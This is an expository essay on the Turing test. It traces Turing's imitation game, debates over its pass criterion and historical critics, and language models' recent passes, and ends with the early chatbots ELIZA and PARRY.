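# The Turing Test as a Measure of Machine Intelligence, and What Language Models Have Shown by Passing It

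## The game Turing proposed in 1950

The Turing test is a typed conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in the philosophy journal *Mind* in October 1950 and called it the "imitation game". For decades it was the best-known measure of machine intelligence, and no program passed it. That changed with large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and which developers then train further to converse and follow instructions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges questioned a person and a program side by side. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play an introverted young person, for the human in 73% of its games.

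Most later tests changed Turing's rules in some way, so the original rules come first.

### A guessing game with a man and a woman

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" and proposes a game to replace it. Answering the question directly would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he considers absurd.

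A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in a separate room from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to decide which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman, but this doesn't help, because the man can say the same. If C asks about hair, the man might describe a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. A and B type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter connecting the two rooms, so that C can't judge by their voices.

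A machine then takes A's part. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would be wrong as often in this version as in the game between a man and a woman.

The typed channel also separates physical from intellectual capacities, so a machine is not penalised for having no face, just as a man should not be penalised for losing a race against an aeroplane. Questions and answers can still reach almost any subject, and Turing's choice of conversation addressed critics of the day who, as Gonçalves (2025) points out in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, saw language as the hallmark of thinking. In Turing's sample answers, the witness (his word for a hidden player) declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate after 15 seconds, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing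 does not comment on the mistake, but it fits a later passage in which he says that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

Turing admitted only digital computers to the game, and he asked whether "imaginable computers" would do well at it, rather than the computers of 1950. With enough storage, enough speed and the right programme, a digital computer can mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states. The question therefore becomes whether one particular computer, suitably enlarged and programmed, could play A satisfactorily while a man plays B.

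Because B is a woman in the opening game, some commentators concluded that the machine has to pass for a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely. He points to a later passage in which B is a man, and to a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that the machine must pretend to be a man. Gonçalves thinks Turing varied the game deliberately. He reads the paper as a thought experiment about how widely digital computers can imitate, with each version as an illustration. Experimenters have generally set the machine against a human of either sex.

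### The criterion and the forecast

Turing's criterion compares how often the interrogator is wrong over many rounds of two games, one with a man and a woman and one with a machine in the man's place. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong at least as often as in the man-woman game. If interrogators go wrong in 40% of the man-woman games, the machine's target is 40%, but if men are poor at passing for women and interrogators go wrong only 15% of the time, the target is 15%. Some readers, including Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, have called the man-woman game a red herring, but Copeland reads it as part of the scoring. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Copeland's reading and used a real man-woman game as its benchmark.

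Turing made a forecast eight pages after he stated the criterion. He believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He presented this as a belief about the pace of progress, alongside another about how educated people would come to speak of machines. The passage does not set 70% as the threshold for success.

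Many readers nonetheless treated Turing's prediction as a pass mark of 30%, because judges who are right 70% of the time are wrong 30% of the time. The University of Reading's press release *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) stated that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. By that rule, the organisers declared that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that simulated a 13-year-old boy, had passed by convincing 33% of 30 judges that it was human.

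Copeland replied within days, in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, that the organisers had confused Turing's prediction about the year 2000 with his criterion for passing. Turing's remarks in a 1952 discussion support this. According to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. He is therefore very unlikely to have considered the five-minute result he expected by 2000 the same achievement. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber added, in the blog post *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), that limiting judges to 70% accuracy is easier than limiting them to the 50% expected by chance. He wrote that ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot of the 1960s, had arguably fulfilled the prediction some thirty-five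 years early.

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), a study by Jones and Bergen, called 30% misidentification "Turing's criterion" but then questioned whether it was the right bar. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that Turing set no strict threshold, and that later interpretations often cite a threshold of about 66.7–70% correct identifications.

Most careful experiments now use chance as the standard. A judge who has to choose between two witnesses and guesses blindly will pick the machine as the human half the time. Jones and Bergen call the share of games in which this happens the machine's *win rate*, so 50% is chance. A machine *passes* when judges do no better than chance at picking out the human, in a test that has detected weaker machines. The second condition is needed because inattentive judges would also score 50% against any program. Jones and Bergen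 therefore put ELIZA through the same games as the language models. If judges can spot ELIZA, their failure to spot another program is evidence about that program.

Turing's criterion counts wrong identifications, so a win rate far above 50% does not count against the machine. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* nevertheless holds that, by the logic of the test, a machine's best possible score is 50%. This has some merit, because judges who choose the machine as the human 73% of the time are responding to some real difference between the witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

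### Three players or two

The 1950 game is a *three-party* test, in which the judge questions a human and a machine and says which is which. In a *two-party* test, the judge questions one witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. Turing also considered the two-party form. He noted in the 1950 paper that the game without player B is already used as the viva voce, an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In the 1952 radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that judges "quite a number of times" and sometimes faces a real man, so that jurors cannot simply answer "machine" every time.

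The two-party form became common because it is easier to run and because, as Jones and Bergen explain in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), its result does not depend on how human a third player seems. In a three-party game, the machine can win because the human witness is dull or evasive.

The three-party game, in which a judge talks with a person and a machine side by side, should be harder for a machine than the two-party form, and Jones and Bergen give two reasons. The judge can compare the machine with an actual person instead of a mental picture of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one witness is human. Without that knowledge, a trusting judge may call every witness human, which gives even an unremarkable machine a high score.

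A two-party score means little unless we know how often interrogators judge real people to be human. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2023 study, the best GPT-4 version passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for human witnesses. A three-party game needs no separate baseline because the human wins every game the machine loses.

Results available by early 2025 also suggested that the three-party game is harder for the machine. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of two-party games, while judges in three-party tests of older language models identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Those studies differed in many other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of the number of players. The three-party form also helps the machine in one respect under a fixed time limit, because the judge has to divide the time between two conversations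 and can ask each witness fewer questions, as Temtsin and colleagues observe.

### What Turing left open

A person who wanted to run the game from the 1950 paper alone would soon have to improvise.

Turing's paper does not fix a length for the game. The usual five-minute limit comes from his prediction of how well machines would play. Competitions and experiments have used limits from two to 25 minutes. Temtsin and colleagues set no limit and found that participants spent more than five minutes on both games, and longer on the man-woman game than on the one with the machine. Turing also does not say how many games to play, mentioning only the use of several interrogators and the compiling of statistics.

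Turing's forecast refers to an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he added that the judges should not be experts about machines. According to Gonçalves, Turing excluded experts because he expected them to explain intelligence away as soon as they could predict a machine's behaviour. This is close to the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that "average interrogator" refers to the pooled verdict of many judges rather than to one person. Neither reading settles who counts as an expert now that many ordinary people talk with chatbots.

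Turing gave the players goals but no stakes, so researchers who want witnesses and judges to try hard have to give them a reason. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a variant in which one person impersonates a particular acquaintance of the judge. They paid the judge and the genuine acquaintance $5 each if the judge answered correctly, and the impersonator $10 if the judge answered incorrectly.

The choice of human witnesses may matter most, because they set the standard the machine has to meet. Turing barely discusses it, although he says that 10⁹ binary digits should be enough for satisfactory play "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a blind man would have no visual knowledge for the judge to test. Kabbach notes that any group of witnesses will represent one time and culture, not people in general. The character a machine plays raises a similar difficulty. Goostman's creator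 said that the boy's age made it reasonable for him not to know everything.

### A machine that learns like a child

The last part of the 1950 paper is about how to build a machine that could play the game. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job by hand if none of their work had to be thrown away. He wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, so one could write a much simpler programme for a child's mind and then teach it, instead of programming an adult mind directly.

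The experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Teaching would rest partly on rewards and punishments, which he defined without reference to feelings. A punishment signal makes the events shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. These signals carry very little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving the machine instructions. Turing expected that the teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. Developers of language models are in a similar position, though they train their models on large amounts of text instead of teaching them step by step.

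This plan affects what counts as fair play. Turing hoped that a machine would pick up human fallibility naturally as it learned, without special coaching, and he asked the reader to reconcile this with his earlier remark about deliberate mistakes. In a 1951 lecture he said that arranging a machine's experiences to build an intended structure into it would be a gross form of cheating. Gonçalves concludes that the test excludes any machine engineered specifically to pass it. That seems too strict, because in 1952, according to IEEE Spectrum, Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to make it appear more like a man. The same disagreement now applies to persona prompts, which tell a model what kind of person to play and how to write. Turing's 1952 rules seem to permit them, though they are hard to defend on Gonçalves's reading.

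### Three questions

People have used the game to answer three questions: whether a machine can seem human, whether it is intelligent, and whether it understands what it says. Judges' verdicts directly measure only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly distinguishes the empirical question of whether computers can do well at the game from the conceptual question of whether we should then credit them with thought. Turing declined to define thinking and offered a criterion for it. According to HuffPost, he granted in 1952 that asking whether machines can pass is not the same as asking whether they think, but he considered the two questions close enough.

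An intelligent machine might fail the game because it does not think like a person, just as a man pretending to be a calculating machine would fail through slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. On Copeland's account, success in the game is therefore arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, much as breathing unaided shows that a person is alive, though a person on a ventilator may be alive too. But a machine might also do well because the judges were careless, the game was short or the human witness was odd, which casts doubt on whether success is sufficient. Jones and Bergen accordingly describe the test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, and they hold that it measures this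 whether or not it measures general intelligence.

It is harder to judge from a transcript whether a machine understands or only seems human. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing responded by imagining an oral exam in which an examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine why its line compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers if they were satisfactory and sustained. If a person gave them, the examiner could reasonably infer understanding, since nobody can memorise a reply to every question an examiner might ask. With a machine, the examiner would first have to rule out that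 it produced the answers in some other way, and the conversation alone may not show that.

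## How conversation came to stand for intelligence

In his 1950 paper, Turing gave only brief reasons for testing machines by conversation. A seventeenth-century argument and his 1949 dispute with colleagues in Manchester make the choice easier to understand.

### Descartes and the talking machine

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes considered how people could recognise a machine that looked and moved like a human being. He thought such a machine might well speak, for example by asking what we wanted if we touched it in one place and crying out that it was hurt if we touched it in another. But he held that it could never vary its words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, which even the least intelligent people can do. He also proposed a second test, because a machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but would still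 fail at others.

Both tests rest on Descartes's view that reason is a universal instrument, which people can apply in any situation, whereas a machine needs a specific arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could in practice have enough parts to cope with everything that comes up in life or conversation. On this view, open-ended replies are a sign of thought, but a few fixed phrases are not.

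The premise was reasonable for clockwork, but it fails for a digital computer, which can take on a new task by running a new programme, without new parts. Turing could therefore keep the link between open-ended conversation and thought while rejecting the conclusion that no machine would ever converse that way.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), suggests that Turing may have borrowed his test from Descartes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland found the test anticipated in the 1668 writings of Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes. Turing did come across Descartes's argument before he published, in a lecture by an opponent.

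### Chess came first

Turing's first choice for testing machine intelligence was chess. In February 1946, he asked in his design for an electronic calculator whether the machine could play it. His 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", written for the National Physical Laboratory, compared several fields in which a machine might show intelligence. Gonçalves (2024) writes in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that Turing ranked learning languages as the most impressive of them because it was the most human. He set it aside because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and the ability to move about.

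Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" ends with an experiment involving a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand. Player C, who is rather poor at chess, exchanges moves with an opponent in another room. The opponent is either A, another poor player, or an operator working the paper machine. Turing wrote that C might find it quite difficult to tell which he was playing, and that he had tried something similar himself. The experiment has the hidden opponent and restricted communication of the imitation game, which Turing published two years later, but C faces only one opponent at a time and they exchange only chess moves.

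Turing already suspected that such a test would measure the observer as well as the machine, writing in the same report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind and training. Someone who has found out the rules of an object's behaviour will feel little temptation to call it intelligent, though someone who has not might be strongly tempted. This is a problem for chess as a test because its rules are public, and a critic can always reply that a program which plays well is only following them.

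### The objections of 1949

Turing's claims for computers already had a prominent opponent in the physicist Douglas Hartree. In a letter to *The Times* in November 1946, Hartree had objected to the phrase "electronic brain", arguing that the machines could do only what their operators told them to do. In a book published in June 1949, he supported the point by citing Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything.

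In June 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a London lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man" that a machine could not equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Newspapers reported the lecture, and Turing told *The Times* that he would not draw the line even at sonnets, although the comparison was a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

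Jefferson also made an argument about language in the lecture. He credited Descartes with the point that a parrot repeats only what someone has taught it and never uses words to express its own thoughts. He granted that much of what goes on in our heads is wordless, but he held that conceptual thinking requires words and that speech marked the leap from the highest animals to man. He thought that if Descartes wanted a seat for the soul, he should have chosen the speech areas of the brain. In his surviving copy of the lecture, Turing marked the passage about Descartes and the parrot in pencil. Gonçalves thinks Turing read the lecture around Christmas 1949.

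The other critic was Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who helped organise two discussions on mind and machine at the University of Manchester in October and December 1949. A rough record of the October meeting survives as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Polanyi argued that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be completely specified. He also argued that the "semantic function", his term for the part of thinking that concerns meaning, lies outside any system of formal rules. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said nobody could work out the programme inside even quite a simple machine, so our inability to find one in the brain does not show that the brain has none.

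The philosopher Dorothy Emmet suggested that the vital difference between humans and machines was consciousness. The mathematician Max Newman thought the interesting question was whether a machine could have produced Kurt Gödel's paper on the limits of formal systems, which had required new ideas and not just the application of a rule. Turing described a machine that would go back over its steps after reaching a contradiction. Jefferson doubted that human beings did this, and Turing answered that mathematicians did.

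Polanyi also dismissed chess. He wrote that a machine can play a routine game automatically, as it can perform any art to the extent that the art's rules can be specified. Gonçalves argues that Turing met this objection in October 1949 and gave up chess for conversation because of it. That date is uncertain, because the remark about chess comes from Polanyi's 1958 book and the notes of the October meeting do not mention chess. The notes do record his more general claim that following the rules of a logical system is quite different from following the rules that govern our own behaviour, and playing chess is an obvious example of the former.

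Jefferson had named language as the mark of human thought, so a machine that mastered it would meet his standard. A test based on conversation also meets Polanyi's complaint, because nobody can write down the rules of good conversation as they can the rules of chess.

### Thought experiment or practical experiment

Drawing on this history, Gonçalves reads the imitation game as a thought experiment that Turing built from concessions to his critics. In his later defence of the test, Gonçalves connects this to the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that an imaginary experiment used in an argument may idealise only in ways an opponent would accept.

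Much of the 1950 paper fits this reading closely. Turing answers nine objections, and the one named after Lady Lovelace takes up Hartree's point. He quotes Jefferson at length when discussing the argument from consciousness. His replies to the "mathematical objection" and to the argument that no set of rules covers human behaviour both correspond to things Polanyi had said. Jefferson had also claimed that nerve impulses depend on continuous chemical quantities, and Turing answered that a digital computer could imitate a continuous calculating machine well enough to fool an interrogator.

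Gonçalves traces even the human player B to Jefferson's lecture, which discussed the mechanical tortoises that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built. Jefferson said that a skilful demonstrator might persuade credulous people that such a toy was a real tortoise, but that another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". The real animal exposes the imitation, as B is supposed to do in Turing's game. Gonçalves points out that a human rival beside the machine appears only in the 1950 version, which Turing wrote with Jefferson's lecture fresh in his mind. The parallel is suggestive, but no document shows Turing making the connection, and Gonçalves himself writes that the design "may have been" an ironic response.

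Gonçalves also compares the way Turing keeps changing the game to the method of thought experiments that the physicist Ernst Mach described. Turing pairs a man with a woman, a machine with a woman, a machine with another machine, and a machine with a man. In Mach's example, one imagines a stone falling from higher and higher above the earth. It never seems plausible that the stone would suddenly stop falling, so one comes to think of the moon as falling too. Turing's sequence starts from cases that his readers would grant: men can sometimes pass for women in a parlour game, and a digital computer can imitate other calculating machines. The reader then has to find the point between these cases and a machine imitating a person where imitation must fail.

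The opposing reading is that Turing proposed a real test and expected someone to run it. Copeland holds this view and considers the game a satisfactory test in the actual world. The text supports this reading well, since Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory evidence for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. Gonçalves treats this remark as rhetoric, partly because Turing's friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing intended the paper as propaganda and read parts of it aloud with a giggle.

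That seems to discount the text too much, since an author can write propaganda for an experiment he wants to see. Turing most likely used the game in 1950 as an aid to argument, because no computer could yet play it, and also expected a real trial about fifty years later. This would explain why he left so many of the rules open. His move to conversation was also only partly a concession. He had called language the most impressive field in 1948, before Jefferson or Polanyi had said anything about it, so their objections gave him a reason to take up a field he already rated highest. He did not abandon chess either. The 1950 paper ends by recommending that researchers try both starting with an abstract activity such as chess and giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it English.

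### What Turing added on the radio

Turing then took part in two BBC broadcasts. In the first, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (May 1951), he gave the simplest form of the argument behind the imitation game. A digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine, so if one of those machines deserves to be called a brain, a computer that imitates it does too. And if real brains are machines of this kind, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

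Turing listed the assumptions. The brain's behaviour has to be predictable by calculation, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum mechanics. The computer needs enough speed and storage, probably at least a hundred times the capacity of the Manchester machine. Someone also has to find the programme, and Turing admitted that nobody knew how. He compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, short of paper and with no idea what to write.

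In the same talk, Turing accepted that some differences between a person and a machine might not show up in any test of behaviour, including a conversation. His example was free will, which people seem to have and a programmed computer does not. He thought our feeling of freedom might be an illusion, or we might really be free in a way that leaves no trace in our behaviour. In the second case, he said, a machine that imitated a man perfectly would still be "a mere sham", and he did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

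In the second broadcast, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (January 1952), Turing debated with Jefferson, Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He said that if pressed to define thinking, he could only call it a sort of buzzing inside his head. He thought it was important to separate the relevant properties of a brain from the irrelevant ones, such as its having the consistency of cold porridge. He preferred not to say that a machine that passed his test could think, because that would beg the question. He suggested calling it a "Grade A" machine instead. He said the question worth discussing was whether any machine could pass, without claiming that one could, and that remark is some of the best evidence for Gonçalves's reading.

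The judges could ask anything. Turing added that their questions need not be real questions, just as a barrister's questions in court are not. IEEE Spectrum reports that around 100,000 people heard the discussion and that several of the listeners the BBC polled complained that nobody had defined thinking.

### A goal for a new field

American researchers took up the idea quickly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, visited Turing in Manchester in October 1950 and cited the paper in 1953. That year he and the mathematician John McCarthy invited Turing to contribute to a book on automata. Turing declined because he was working on the mathematics of biological growth. He died in June 1954.

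In their preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), Shannon and McCarthy described the imitation game as a definition of thinking, although Turing had offered only a criterion. They liked that it referred to observable behaviour and avoided what they called metaphysical notions such as consciousness. They also objected that a machine could, in principle, pass by looking up ready-made replies in a large enough dictionary. Copeland replies that this objection works only against a definition, which has to hold in every imaginable world, including worlds in which such a dictionary would fit inside a computer.

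Behaviour was also central to the document that gave artificial intelligence its name. In 1955 McCarthy and Shannon, with Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester, proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College. They defined the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Like Turing's test, this definition applies a standard for human behaviour to machines, but it does not require an interrogator, a conversation or passing for a person. A program that only proved theorems or played draughts could therefore count as progress. The four researchers also conjectured that someone could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, whereas Turing expected machines to acquire much of their ability by learning.

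This helps to explain why the best-known measure in the field had very little influence on what most researchers built. Gonçalves finds no sign that McCarthy or Minsky ever considered running the game. In a 1963 collection, the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman called it the best test yet proposed, despite its flaws. Minsky wrote in 1967 that he found Turing's replies to the objections satisfactory and would not repeat them. He advised on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and in the accompanying novel the computer HAL can easily pass the Turing test. These researchers thought the paper had settled an argument, so they could get on with other work.

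Most of the people who tried to make programs pass were outside this group. They ranged from Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, to the entrants for the annual Loebner Prize, which Minsky asked its sponsor to revoke in 1995. By then the test's standing had fallen. In a 1996 essay, Blay Whitby, a philosopher of computing, argued that the test had inspired AI researchers until about 1966, then distracted them from more promising work, later occupied mainly philosophers, and now belonged to history. The psychologist Robert French, who surveyed the test's first fifty years in 2000, thought opinion of it had followed the mood of AI research, from the optimism of the 1960s to a later recognition of how hard the remaining problems were. He still expected the test to matter to future generations. In a 2013 interview, Minsky called it something of a joke and said Turing had never meant it as the way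 to decide whether a machine was really intelligent.

### Why conversation looks like good evidence

No one can observe intelligence directly, so any test of it has to use a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for it. Conversation has advantages as a proxy.

Turing's imitation game avoids the need to define "machine" or "thinking" by looking at what happens when people talk to a machine. This mattered in 1950, when the *Oxford English Dictionary* described a machine, in one sense of the word, as the opposite of a being with life, consciousness and will. One of the first published replies to Turing quoted that entry against him. By that definition, a thinking machine was a contradiction in terms, and no discovery about computers could have changed that.

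Conversation can also cover any topic. An interrogator can move from poetry to arithmetic to gossip and follow up on an answer that sounds rehearsed. Unlike a chess program, which can be designed for one game, a witness must answer questions that cannot be predicted. Because the players type, the interrogator cannot reject a machine for its looks or voice.

Another argument for the test is fairness. In IEEE Spectrum, Diane Proudfoot summarises Turing's message as a demand not to hold computers to a higher standard than people. We decide that our neighbours think from ordinary dealings with them, without examining their brains.

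But we have other evidence about a neighbour besides ordinary dealings. We know that the neighbour has the same kind of brain as we do, grew up among people and learned to talk while learning to do many other things. We also know from long experience that people cannot talk well about whatever comes up without thinking. They can recite or bluff, but not for long under unexpected questions. These facts make good conversation reliable evidence of thought in people. Turing's game applies the same inference to machines, for which nobody has established those facts.

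### Training on the thing measured

A proxy can stop working when people start to target it. Suppose a school uses a vocabulary test to estimate how much its pupils read, since children learn many of their words from books. If teachers then drill pupils on the words in the test, scores rise without any increase in reading, because the pupils have learned those words another way. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them as targets.

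The effect on the Turing test can be put in terms of probability. The odds that a machine thinks, after it has passed, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(pass | it thinks) ÷ P(pass | it does not think).

Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being able to think, and a thinking machine would pass nine times in ten. If an unthinking machine would pass only one time in a hundred, a pass raises the probability that the machine thinks to about 99%. If an unthinking machine would pass six times in ten, a pass raises it only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the strength of the evidence depends mostly on how likely a machine is to pass without thinking. For human beings that chance is close to zero. For machines it depends on how people build them, and training a program to converse like a person can raise it a great deal.

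Chess is an earlier example of an ability that stood for intelligence. Good human players think hard, so good play looked like a sign of thought. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. McCarthy was disappointed because the program owed its strength mainly to searching enormous numbers of positions, which no person could do, and used many millions of times as much computing as a human player needs. After that, strong chess was no longer much evidence of general intelligence in a machine, although it remained a sign of careful thought in a person.

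Exhaustive search seemed unworkable for conversation, because people can say far too many things for a machine to check them all. Newman made a similar point about chess in the 1952 discussion. He said a programmer could spend an hour or two writing a routine to analyse the whole game, but it would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that this time factor involved all the real technical difficulty.

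Language models learn to predict what a person wrote next, and a judge in a Turing test asks whether a reply is what a person would have written, so the training target and the test are nearly the same. This does not show that the models cannot think. Training favours whatever produces human-sounding text, which might include real competence as well as shallow habits of style, since the surest way to continue a worked argument correctly may be to follow the argument. How much each contributes to passing also depends on how hard the test is. Style can be enough in a few minutes of small talk, but is much less likely to be enough in a long examination by a specialist.

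Turing's remark that it would be cheating to arrange a machine's experiences towards an intended result makes sense, because a pass is more likely to reflect abilities the machine has for other reasons if nobody has prepared it for the game. Language models fall between the two cases, because they are trained to predict text rather than to play the game, but a persona prompt does prepare them for it.

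Gonçalves sees the success of language models as a scientific discovery. He holds that they have mastered human language by learning from patterns of use instead of hand-written rules, and he asks who would have said beforehand that learning and using language required no intelligence. He suspects that people who now dismiss the achievement are showing the AI effect. Some of them probably are. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so critics who concluded from it that chess does not need general intelligence had learned something. The fair way to distinguish such a lesson from the AI effect is to test the machine directly on the abilities that good conversation was supposed to guarantee, such as solving unfamiliar problems and keeping track of what words refer to.

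## Chatbots and contests before language models

Some people began to mistake computer programs for humans in the 1960s, long before any program could talk sensibly about whatever topic came up. Programmers used scripts and well-chosen characters, and later benefited from contest rules that kept judges from asking difficult questions.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, it was the first program designed to converse with people. Weizenbaum explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (1966), hoping the explanation would make readers think less of the program.

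ELIZA works from a *script*, a list of keywords with rules attached. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords. His best-known script made the program reply like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who largely reflects patients' statements back to them.

If a user types "You are very helpful", ELIZA looks up each word in its dictionary, from left to right, and finds one keyword, "you". It replaces "you" with "I", giving "I are very helpful", and tries the patterns listed under "you". One requires the words "I remind you of" and doesn't match. The next requires "I are" with any number of words on either side, and it matches. ELIZA uses this pattern to split the sentence into an empty part, "I", "are" and "very helpful", a step called *decomposition*. A *reassembly rule* attached to the pattern then puts "What makes you think I am" in front of the last part. ELIZA prints "What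 makes you think I am very helpful" without using the meaning of "very helpful" at any step. The next time the pattern matches, ELIZA uses the next reassembly rule on its list, and it repeats a rule only after using them all.

Other rules make the replies seem more perceptive. Keywords have ranks, and in "I know everybody laughed at me" the word "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA asks "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum assumed that people who say "everybody" usually have someone in mind. If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints something like "Please go on", or returns to an earlier sentence containing "my". In his sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there, which she had mentioned near the start. ELIZA had stored that earlier sentence and used it because "Bullies"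 contained no keyword.

Weizenbaum chose a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The user supplies the knowledge and insight that the program lacks.

### The ELIZA effect

Some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Weizenbaum called this "a striking form of Turing's test". He asked what experimental design would make the test more rigorous, but he did not run such an experiment. In a 1976 book he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The *ELIZA effect* is the tendency to see understanding in a program that responds by simple tricks, and it can persist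 in people who know they are talking to a machine.

Turing had anticipated the reaction of ELIZA's users. In a 1948 report he remarked that seeing intelligence depends partly on the observer, which applies to them as well as to chess players. Gonçalves points to another passage in the report, where Turing says that playing chess against a machine gives a definite feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive". Weizenbaum wrote that once an observer understands how a program works, the magic crumbles and the observer moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

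Weizenbaum did not think that keeping a conversation going showed understanding. He wrote that the crucial test is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded almost everything the user typed. Its script also served largely to hide misunderstandings, whereas a program must reveal them to learn from a conversation.

### PARRY and the psychiatrists

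Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist working in Stanford's computer science department, tried to test this sort of impression in an experiment. His program PARRY simulated a paranoid patient. It searched each sentence for signs of malevolence, such as an insult or a threat, and adjusted variables for fear, anger and mistrust. It then chose a reply from prepared lists. If anger was high, the reply might be a counter-attack.

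Colby and Hilf (1972) reported their test of PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient, in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that one of them was a program. Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer model, and asked which it was. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right (51%). They sent the same pairs to 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied were right (48%). Both results are about what guessing would produce.

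The judges could only read conversations. The interviewers were making a diagnosis and had no reason to look for signs of a machine. Colby and Hilf admitted that the program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing themselves.

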